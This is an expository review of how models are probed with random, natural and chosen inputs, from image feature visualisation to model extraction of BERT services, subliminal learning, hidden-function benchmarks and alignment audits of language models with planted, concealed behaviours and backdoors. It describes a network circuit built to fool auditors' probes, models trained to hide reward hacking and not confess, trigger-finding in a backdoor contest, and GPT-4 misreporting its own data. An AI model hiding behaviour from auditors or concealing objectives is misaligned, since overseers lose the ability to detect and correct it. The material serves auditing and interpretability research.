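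In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people without reference images did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople. With just one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was about 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image.

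Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. A more important limitation is that they made the task as easy as possible by choosing test images with extremely high and low activations. Someone who can tell these apart may still be unable to predict responses in the middle of the range.

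Synthetic images might still be better for separating features that usually occur together. Most photographs that show a dog's eye also show its face, so they don't show which of the two a unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

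People were right 60% of the time without any reference images. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, and photographs did equally well within the margin of error. Combining the two, or blurring all but the most important part of each photograph, did not help further. Two of the researchers also took the test and gained no clear advantage from synthetic images. So synthetic images had no advantage over photographs even on a task chosen to suit them, and people learned little more from either kind of reference than they could guess from the test photograph itself.

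### Synthetic images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisations can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects, with 99.49% accuracy, whether the input is a natural image or comes from the visualisation procedure. For natural images, the circuit passes on the response of the original unit, which might detect feathers. For images from the procedure, it passes on the response of a different unit, such as a donut detector. Anyone who visualises the unit therefore sees a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. They also made units whose visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

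This is the image counterpart of a model that behaves differently when tested. The circuit works because the probes are easy to tell apart from ordinary inputs, as white noise would be. An auditor who relied on such probes or on white noise could miss whatever the network's owner wanted to hide.

Networks that nobody has tampered with may have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception V1's activations for photographs of a class differed from its activations for a synthetic image of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as different from those for the synthetic "cat" image as from those for photographs of other classes, such as airplanes or pizza. The similarity to the synthetic image increased only in later layers. The network thus processes the synthetic image largely differently before producing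 the same output, so the features in that image may not be the ones it uses to recognise a cat in a photograph.

They also proved a limit on predicting an arbitrary neural network's outputs from only the inputs at which it reaches its maximum and minimum, and the values there. No prediction rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two values. The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy of Borowski's participants because it concerns the worst function that fits the information, whereas the participants were predicting units in one trained network and had their own knowledge of what photographs contain.

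Optimised images also produce responses outside the natural range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts human brain activity. In a face-selective area, the predicted response to an optimised image was about four times as strong as the response to a portrait photograph. White noise produces mostly weak responses, so neither probe directly measures the range in between, where most photographs fall.

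### Searching with words and generated pictures

Image generators now let researchers search for what a classifier responds to using only realistic pictures. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this by searching for words instead of pixel patterns. It needs the classifier's output probabilities, which is more than the labels used for the noise templates, but no weights, gradients or training images.

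The search for a class starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class. UNBOX checks whether this probability is rising or falling compared with a running average, and how far it is from a threshold. A lookup table translates the result into a written instruction, such as to try a different subject or make a small adjustment. One language model uses the instruction to suggest an edit, and another rewrites the prompt. The cycle stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the target class.

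UNBOX also stores prompts that gave the target class a probability of at least 1%. It generates a separate picture for each meaningful word in those prompts and describes the class with the five words whose pictures give it the highest probabilities. In a test on ten classes, the similarity between the descriptions and the class names was 0.90 with the stored prompts and 0.50 without them, where 1 is a perfect match.

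Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes and two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and a vision transformer. On ResNet50, the similarity between UNBOX's words and the class names was 0.64. CLIP-Dissect, which uses the weights and a set of images, scored 0.77, and random words scored 0.03. On the transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49, the highest of the four methods compared, while CLIP-Dissect fell to 0.27. UNBOX did less well when the researchers used the words to match validation photographs to their classes, scoring 0.43 on the transformer against 0.63 for WWW, another method with access to weights and images.

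Similarity to the class name has the same weakness as the accuracy of the MNIST templates, because a description scores higher when it matches the correct answer. Some of the most interesting findings would lower the score. UNBOX found that water, waves or marine animals could trigger ResNet50's "snorkel" class, and that the transformer's "space bar" class responded to scenes of people typing even when the key was not visible. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a real bias in the classifier. It may equally reflect a failed search, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. It would be better to test how well the five words predict the classifier's labels for new photographs.

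Stronger evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. A classifier trained on it tends to rely on the background. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the researchers generated pictures that strongly activated each class, had another model describe them, and counted the most frequent terms, which included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. They used these terms to find training pictures whose background suggested the wrong class, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the groups it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% when the researchers knew the true groups. The researchers had therefore found a shortcut that caused errors. They needed training data to retrain the classifier, but not to find the terms.

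The generator has learned its own associations, which can still mislead the investigator. A prompt that mentions only a snorkel will often produce a picture that also contains water, so a high probability does not show whether the classifier responded to the snorkel or the water. A picture of waves without a snorkel is more informative. The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run of 1,000 steps takes more than four hours for a single class. Borji and Lin's million noise images took about two minutes for all classes combined.

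UNBOX can only find features that words can describe. It did poorly on the howler monkey class, whose photographs often contain dense foliage and subtle combinations of texture and shape. Changing the prompt had little effect on the probability, and the search went back and forth without settling on a description. White noise does not depend on a vocabulary, so it could in principle detect such a texture or a meaningless patch in a corner, if the classifier's response to partial matches is strong enough to measure.

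## Experiments on language models with random, natural and chosen text

In 2019, researchers queried several text classifiers with only random words and made working copies of them from the answers. This is the strongest evidence that random text can serve as a probe, although other factors accounted for much of the success. One would expect random text to reveal little about a language model, since it almost never contains a particular phrase.

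### Copying classifiers with random words

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied how easily someone could steal a classifier that a company offers online. The thief submits texts, records the answers and trains a new network to give the same answers. The copy describes the original in the sense that it predicts the original's outputs, and one can measure how accurately it does so. But the copy is another network and just as hard to read, so it explains nothing by itself.

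The originals were versions of BERT, a 2018 transformer that converts each token of a text into a list of numbers. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of ordinary text (pretraining) and released the weights. Krishna and colleagues trained it further on four tasks. For SST2, the network classified a sentence as positive or negative. For MNLI, it classified one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neither. For SQuAD, it answered a question by marking a few words in a paragraph, and for BoolQ it answered yes or no.

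The researchers made each copy by starting from the same public BERT and training it on the original's answers to one of two kinds of text. The random text was words drawn from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and the natural text was Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs, with some words replaced and artificial questions added where the task needed them. Neither required the originals' training data. For each copy, the researchers queried the original as many times as there were examples in its training data, then tested the copy on real examples of the task.

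| Task | Original | Copy from random text | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2), accuracy | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Inference (MNLI), accuracy | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Questions (SQuAD), F1 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ), accuracy | 76.1% | did not converge | 66.8% |

F1 measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Krishna and colleagues suggest that random text failed on BoolQ because a yes or no carries little information, or because the original model was itself not very good. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1% on BoolQ.

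More queries helped on some tasks. With ten times as many random queries, the SQuAD copy's F1 score rose from 79.1 to 85.8, while the sentiment copy's accuracy stayed at 90.1%. The researchers estimated that the sentiment queries cost about $62 and their most expensive attack about $500. Training the copies without the originals' probabilities made little difference. When the researchers trained the Wikipedia sentiment copy on labels alone, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

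The sentiment experiment came closest to white noise. Each query was a sequence of words drawn independently and uniformly from the 10,000 most common in the Wikipedia collection. One query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the original model rated it 76.54% negative. Random words probably work here because many words shift the rating toward positive or negative on their own. If the queries had 20 words on average, each word would have occurred about 135 times in the 67,349 queries, which is often enough to estimate its first-order effect.

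### How much the random words contributed

On the other tasks, drawing words independently was not enough, so Krishna and colleagues built some of the task's structure into the queries. When they drew both MNLI sentences independently, the original almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy reached only 54.6%. Replacing three words of the first sentence to make the second raised this to 78.1%. For SQuAD, they drew the paragraph's words with their natural frequencies and built the question from words in the paragraph, with a word such as "what" at the start and a question mark at the end. Leaving out the opening word and the question mark reduced the copy's score from 79.1 to 71.0 F1. Also giving every word the same probability reduced it to 52.8. A good deal of the copy's score therefore came from the researchers' knowledge of what real questions look like.

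Like the originals, the copies also started with BERT's pretraining on English. To measure the effect of this, the researchers trained QANet, a smaller network without such pretraining, on the SQuAD original's answers. It reached 79.5 F1 with real questions, so it was large enough to learn the task, but it reached 55.9 with random text and 58.9 with Wikipedia text. Switching from real questions to random text lowered QANet's score by 23.6 points, compared with 11.5 for BERT. This QANet still used word vectors learned from other text. Without them, it scored 70.3 with real questions and 43.2 with random text.

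Krishna and colleagues also compared originals with each other. They trained five on SQuAD with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. On real questions that the networks had not trained on, pairs of them agreed at 90.4 F1. Agreement dropped to 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random text. Much of an original's response to random text therefore depends on chance elements of its training run. Someone comparing two of these networks by their answers to random text would conclude that they were very different, although users would hardly notice if one replaced the other.

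These figures also provide a baseline for judging the copies. On real questions, the copy made from random text agreed with its original at 78.1 F1. A second original, trained on the same data without querying the first, would agree with it at about 90, because networks that answer most questions correctly will usually give the same answers. The same was true of the average training digits in the experiments on images. On new random queries, where correctness means little, the copy agreed with its original at 50.5 F1, about nine points more than separately trained originals agree with one another. For Wikipedia queries, the corresponding figures are 59.2 for the copy and 53.0 for separately trained originals. These small margins are a better estimate of what the copying captured about one particular network.

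Copies trained on random queries that the five originals answered alike did better than copies trained on the same number of random queries chosen without regard to agreement. But these agreed-on queries apparently made little sense to people. Three annotators answered 20 of them and on average gave the networks' answer only 22% of the time. On real questions, they gave the correct answer 77% of the time.

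The kind of natural text also matters. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied a BERT classifier of news topics that was 94.5% accurate. The copy was 90.5% accurate when they queried the original with news articles and 88.6% accurate when they used product reviews. For a classifier of Yelp reviews, querying with reviews gave the more accurate copy, at 94.1% compared with 91.1% for news.

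### Models that write

A classifier has to return one of its labels for any text, but a chat model can reply that a message makes no sense. Random text would therefore probably be much less useful with a chat model. Krishna and colleagues tested a similar case, using a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions have no answer. The original model marked 97.2% of the random queries as unanswerable, so its replies contained little information about how it answers real questions. The copy trained on those replies scored 26.6 F1 on answerable questions, compared with 82.1 for the original.

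Researchers who copy chat models tend to choose their queries more carefully. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that random queries are enough to copy BERT-based services. Its example for GPT-style models is Lion, which generates difficult instructions and uses feedback to generate more. According to the survey, Lion matched ChatGPT's performance with 70,000 queries. However, a copy could perform as well as ChatGPT without refusing the same requests or making the same mistakes.

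Copies of chat models can also match the originals closely on some tasks but poorly on others. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) compares commercial models with small models trained to imitate them. The gap was below 1% in summarisation but clear in reasoning, translation and writing structured text.

Seemingly random text can also carry information about the model that generated it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although a reader could not have found any reference to cats in the numbers. The effect appeared reliably in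 GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in two small open models.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits form clusters and that training a student on one teacher's outputs can also strengthen related traits. Questioning a student may therefore identify the cluster a teacher's trait belongs to, but not the exact trait. Similar traits emerge together early in training and become more distinct later.

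### What odd inputs do reveal

The five original SQuAD models gave different answers on random text because their training did not determine what the answers should be. Such inputs are therefore useful for telling networks apart, but not for describing how a network performs its task.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins found tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely. Many of these tokens caused GPT-3 to give varying outputs at a setting that should always produce the same one. A forum post, *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct models*, offers a partial explanation. The strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build GPT-2's token list, but apparently not in the text it used to train the later models. The models' vectors for these tokens may therefore have stayed close to their random starting values. If so, models trained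 from the same starting values should respond to the tokens similarly.

The post tested this on OpenAI's "Instruct" models, which are base models that the company had tuned to follow instructions. It asked each one to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", noted a token that the model strongly favoured in reply, and then checked which base model gave that token an unusually high probability.

| Tuned model | Favoured token | Closest base model | Highest among the other base models |
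|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada, 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage, 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie, 2.8% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002, 32% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | code-davinci-002, 33% | 0.06% |

The last three matches are striking, and the base model of the two davinci models was already known. A reader pointed out that the match for ada is weak. Two other tuned models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, matched no base model. The author also used three different endings for the prompt, which left some room to pick the one that worked. Another reader called for a thorough analysis of false positives and false negatives on models of known origin.

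Comparing the tuned models directly could have missed the relationship. When asked for the string, code-davinci-002 produces both "disperse" and "distribute". One of its descendants produces "disperse" and the other "distribute", and text-davinci-002 assigns almost no probability to "dist".

The post also contains a more ambitious proposal by a contributor called JDP, who hopes to detect models that would behave well in training and badly afterwards. He would examine their outputs on strange inputs early in training, before they are capable enough to evade the test. A reader objected that the fingerprints distinguish base models by differences in their starting weights that may mean nothing. A test for deception would have to ignore these differences and respond only to those that indicate deception, and its developers would need a model they knew to be deceptive for comparison. The objection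 is serious because *SeedPrints* (2025) reports that the random starting weights alone give a language model a lasting identity, so a probe can identify models very well without measuring their intentions.

Random prompts can also reveal facts about a model's structure that hold for every input, such as its hidden width. This is the length d of the list of numbers h from which the model computes its next token. In the last step, the model multiplies h by a fixed table W, which has one row per token, to get a list s = Wh with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Whatever the prompt, s is a combination of the d columns of W. An investigator can therefore find the width by collecting the scores for more than d varied prompts and counting how many of the lists are linearly independent. For GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the count would stop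 at 768 however many prompts she added.

Random text works as well as any other for this purpose, but the calculation needs the scores, which a strict black box does not return. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers recovered part of the weights of production language models in 2024 through carefully designed queries. No one could work out which requests a model refuses from its width or a few of its weights.

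### Letting the answers steer the search

An investigator can use the model's answers to choose the next inputs, instead of drawing all inputs in advance. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tried this on GPT-4 to find which colours it associates with six things, including lemons, strawberries and eggshells. Each colour was described by three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. The simplest approach was to draw colours at random and ask whether each one matched a strawberry, but this wastes most of the questions because few random colours resemble a strawberry's.

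In their main method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the search starts from any colour x and proposes another, x′. The new colour is usually close to x, but one time in ten it can be anywhere. GPT-4 chooses which of the two better matches a strawberry, and its choice becomes the next starting point. Let p(x) be the strength with which GPT-4 associates colour x with strawberries. The method assumes that GPT-4 chooses x′ with probability

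p(x′)/(p(x) + p(x′)).

If the search visits each colour with frequency p, moves from x to x′ occur in proportion to p(x)p(x′)/(p(x) + p(x′)). Swapping x and x′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the frequencies stay at p. The search therefore concentrates on relevant colours and still has a definite target, which the bred noise images in psychology lack.

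The result depends on the assumed rule of choice. If GPT-4 were more decisive than assumed, so that its odds of choosing x′ over x were the square of p(x′)/p(x), the search would in the long run visit colours with frequencies proportional to p². A colour twice as typical as another would then turn up four times as often, and nobody could detect the error from the list of visited colours.

Zhu and colleagues ran four searches of 500 steps for each object and compared the results with colours that people had chosen in an earlier study. They measured the difference with a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. MCMC came closest to the human colours for four of the six objects, but its distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Part of that distance may be sampling error, since they spread 500 colours over 1,800 bins.

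The comparison also measures resemblance to people. A test of faithfulness would instead check whether the recovered distribution predicts GPT-4's choices between new pairs of colours.

### Sentences on which models disagree

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, also compared models with people, but their method of choosing inputs has wider uses. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and tested how well nine language models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, predicted the answers. A prediction was correct if the model gave the chosen sentence the higher probability.

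On random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the nine models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. The researchers then searched Reddit for pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders. For example, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA and all ten people who saw the pair ranked them the other way. On such pairs, many of the differences between models were significant, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best.

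To separate the models further, the researchers used a program that replaced words in a natural sentence to lower its probability under one model without lowering it under another. On these new sentences, the three weakest models predicted people's choices less accurately than chance. People also tended to prefer the natural sentence to an altered version that had at least as high a probability under a model. Even the strongest models had this fault, which ordinary sentences would not have exposed.

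The program built the pairs to make one of two models fail, so a score below 50% does not mean that a model usually mispredicts people's judgements. The pairs exaggerate differences that rarely matter for sentences from Reddit. The random pairs fairly represented how similar the models are on ordinary sentences, and the selected pairs showed where they differ. Random words also made the original SQuAD models disagree, but in that case nobody could tell which network was right.

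### The inputs with the strongest response

Another way to choose text is to search for the phrases that make part of a system respond most strongly. SASC does this for text modules, meaning anything that takes in text and returns a number, and then summarises the phrases in words. For example, if the phrases were "guitar solo", "string quartet" and "drum kit", the summary might be "music". The summary is easy to read, but it depends on which phrases the search included, and it describes only the text that produces the module's highest outputs.

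Even the most effective real word may activate a unit far less than the strongest possible input. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) applied feature visualisation, the gradient-based method from the image experiments, to 924 units of BERT. The method optimised a vector instead of choosing a word, and the vector could lie between words or outside the region that words occupy. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most effective real word.

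These inputs did not resemble any word. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.124, on a scale where "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the units, the word closest to the input was not the one that activated the unit most. An input came close to words in meaning only when Baeumel and colleagues optimised it for 250 to 450 units together.

They conclude that real words capture only about 3% of a unit's potential, so explanations based on words may be unfaithful. This holds if the aim is to describe the function on all possible vectors, but the other 97% is irrelevant to predicting what BERT does with text, because no text produces the inputs that would reach it.

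### One unit, several meanings

Natural text avoids impossible inputs, but a description based on it may apply only to the collection the text came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten that most strongly activated a given unit. Their method requires access to activations, but black-box descriptions can also fail to apply beyond the collection they were based on.

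Among questions from Quora, unit 221 of the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences it responded to most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. An investigator who saw only the Quora results might reasonably have called the unit a song-title detector.

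To check whether this held for other units, the researchers asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sets were selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of random sets. This suggests the patterns were mostly real, but they changed with the collection of text, and units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random combinations of units produced patterns about as often (82%), so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

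Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten at the far end of any direction are likely to be near each other and have something in common. The four collections occupy largely separate regions, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

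Some patterns held across all four collections. The researchers sorted sentences by how strongly they activated a unit and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with activation. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The words in these pairs included common ones such as "can", "is" and "she".

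Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and studying only units that promote a particular next token. The prompts that activated these units most came from at least two parts of The Pile, which makes a consistent interpretation more credible. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

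## Tests in which the true behaviour is known

The annotators who looked for patterns in BERT's units could not look up what a unit really did, and anyone who describes a language model has the same problem. They can test a description's predictions on new inputs, but they will miss any behaviour that those inputs don't trigger. To measure how much investigators miss, researchers write a function with a known rule, or train a model to have a known behaviour, and ask people or programs that haven't been told the rule or behaviour to find it. Borji and Lin did something similar when they trained an image classifier to misread zeros with a patch in the corner, although they knew where to look.

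### Functions with a hidden rule

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions created for this purpose. A thousand take a number and a thousand take a string of letters. The rest take words and imitate parts of a language model. For example, one gives a high value to anything connected with plants, and another turns a country into its capital unless the country is in Asia. A small language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the word functions by following instructions that the investigator can't see.

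Real networks rarely behave as neatly as a formula, so the researchers complicated many of the functions. They added random noise to the outputs of some numeric functions, replaced the values of others over part of the range, and trained small neural networks to approximate others.

The investigator is a language model. It chooses inputs, using earlier outputs to decide what to try next, and finally writes a description of the function, along with code if the function takes numbers or strings. In one session, GPT-4 began with "cat dog fish tree car house" and got a high value only for "car". It then tried other vehicles: "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function detects ground transportation. The true concept was road transport, as GPT-4 should have suspected from the low score for "train".

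GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code was accurate enough for 33% of the numeric functions and reproduced 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions in words passed more often, at 82% for strings, 78% for factual relations and 56% for concepts. The test of these descriptions was easier, because a second language model only had to use each one to pick the right example out of three, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

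Many failures on concepts came from the choice of inputs. The models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers supplied ten words, two of them related to the concept, GPT-4's success rose from 56% to 89%. It also reached 89% when it saw only those ten words and their outputs and could not run its own experiments.

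GPT-4 could also misreport good data. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7 and is flat on either side. GPT-4 evaluated it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got values of 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. But it reported that the fall happens between −6 and 0, and described some noise that the function doesn't have. Its code would still pass, because its squared error is about 4% of the function's mean square and the limit is 10%. The error is this small because the code is badly wrong on only roughly 12 of the 256 units in the tested range.

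The score can miss small irregular regions in the same way, since many are only 5 to 20 units long. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models often captured a function's overall behaviour but missed these regions. Noisy, corrupted and composite functions were usually harder to describe than simple ones.

### What stronger models can do

Later benchmarks set different and often harder problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models 96 hidden functions to work out. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with more than 70% accuracy on most of the easy functions, but its average fell below 40% on some of the hard ones. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of them, and the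 weakest model beat one.

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder task. The investigator can send signals to the pins of a simulated chip and read the outputs, and has six hours to build a circuit that behaves identically. There are 18 chips, including processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. In the version with no hint about the chip's purpose, six models together passed every hidden test in 26 of 216 trials (12.0%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than the other four, but even if all 26 passes were theirs, they failed in 46 of their 72 trials.

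Sixteen submissions, counting trials with and without hints, scored above 99% but failed at least one test. Gou and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a rebuilt image decoder that works on an uninterrupted stream but fails when the device receiving its output stalls. The 2026 models can recover far more complicated systems than GPT-4 could, but they still make errors in unusual conditions that their experiments did not cover.

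### Language models with a planted behaviour

An auditor of a language model must find the planted behaviour among many ordinary ones, whereas a hidden function has only one rule to find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores instead of doing tasks well (a form of reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

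Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model investigator that can play it repeatedly. The investigator could chat with the target, search the target's training data and use tools that read its internals. It found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used this game while developing the investigator, so it may succeed less often on other models.

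Anthropic says the tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Conversation alone worked better in a different test, where another program uncovered 7 out of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models. However, it produced many suspicious transcripts, and a person had to read them to decide which mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared different kinds of access on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten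 guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies with forced opening words | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the target wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Batches of continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
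| Internals altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they let the investigator do more than a user of a chat service can. They also use a helper model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, success stayed at about 35%.

Some behaviours were easy to find by chatting because they appeared in ordinary replies, while others depended on an input that few people would think of. An auditor can sometimes get such inputs from the model itself. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting. When a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour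 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confessing.

The score for continuing raw text should be treated with more caution. This tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but helped much less on models trained on conversations. The documents contained thousands of descriptions of the models' behaviour, so the tool may have recovered a description rather than evidence of how the models act.

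The investigator sometimes misidentified a behaviour despite having evidence of it. One model became much more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

### Random text with the internals visible

Random inputs can reveal much more when the investigator can read a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models finetuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated passages of web text through each model before and after finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over all passages.

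They interpreted the average in two ways. First, they inserted it into a model's activations to see which words it made likely. Second, they added an enlarged copy of it to the trained model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as in the subliminal-learning experiment described earlier. With the first method, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens, although each had a probability below 1%. With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

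The researchers gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% without sending any prompts. An investigator without the activation results identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. This second investigator did well mainly on models trained to play a word-guessing game, whose replies showed openly what they were doing.

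Averaging works here because the training shifted the activations in much the same direction on any text, so the shift remains after differences that depend on the passage have mostly cancelled. The shift may be too small to change which word the model writes, so the outputs can look normal. Because the method relies on a shift that is present on any text, it would miss a behaviour that changes the activations only when a rare trigger appears, unless training on that behaviour also changed the activations on text without the trigger.

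The comparison does not isolate the value of reading internals on random inputs, because the passages were real web text rather than independently drawn tokens, and the investigator without activation results chose its own prompts. The study does show directly that arbitrary text can be informative when one reads internals. The evidence that random text reveals little through outputs alone comes from other work, such as the question-answering model in the previous section that marked nearly all random queries as unanswerable. Together, the results suggest that an investigator limited to outputs has to choose inputs much more carefully than one who can see activations.

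### The Jane Street challenge

A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street gives an informal example of how hard it can be to find hidden triggers in language models. Contestants could download a small warm-up model, but most could query the three very large models only through a service that returned replies and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is one contestant's account. Prompts and activations revealed many oddities, such as one model answering "banana" by repeating the word endlessly, but no solution for the large models.

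Comparing weights was more productive. The contestant took the difference between the weights of the warm-up model and the public model it came from, multiplied it by about five and added it back. The altered model began spelling out the digits of the golden ratio. This suggested a mathematical trigger, and the unaltered warm-up model did the same when asked for a huge number of digits of pi.

In one of the large models, the altered weights pointed to tokens containing the letter O and full stops. The contestant tried small grids of these symbols, and the model responded by computing the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. It responded normally when "Solve this:" was placed above the grid, so someone relying on prompts would have had to send a bare grid without a reason to do so. The other two models remained unsolved. Prompts and activations failed for this contestant,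 a self-described beginner with little time and money, but a better-equipped team might have succeeded with them.

### Whether planted behaviours are representative

Success rates on planted behaviours would be misleading if those behaviours were much easier or harder to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training, and there are reasons to expect either.

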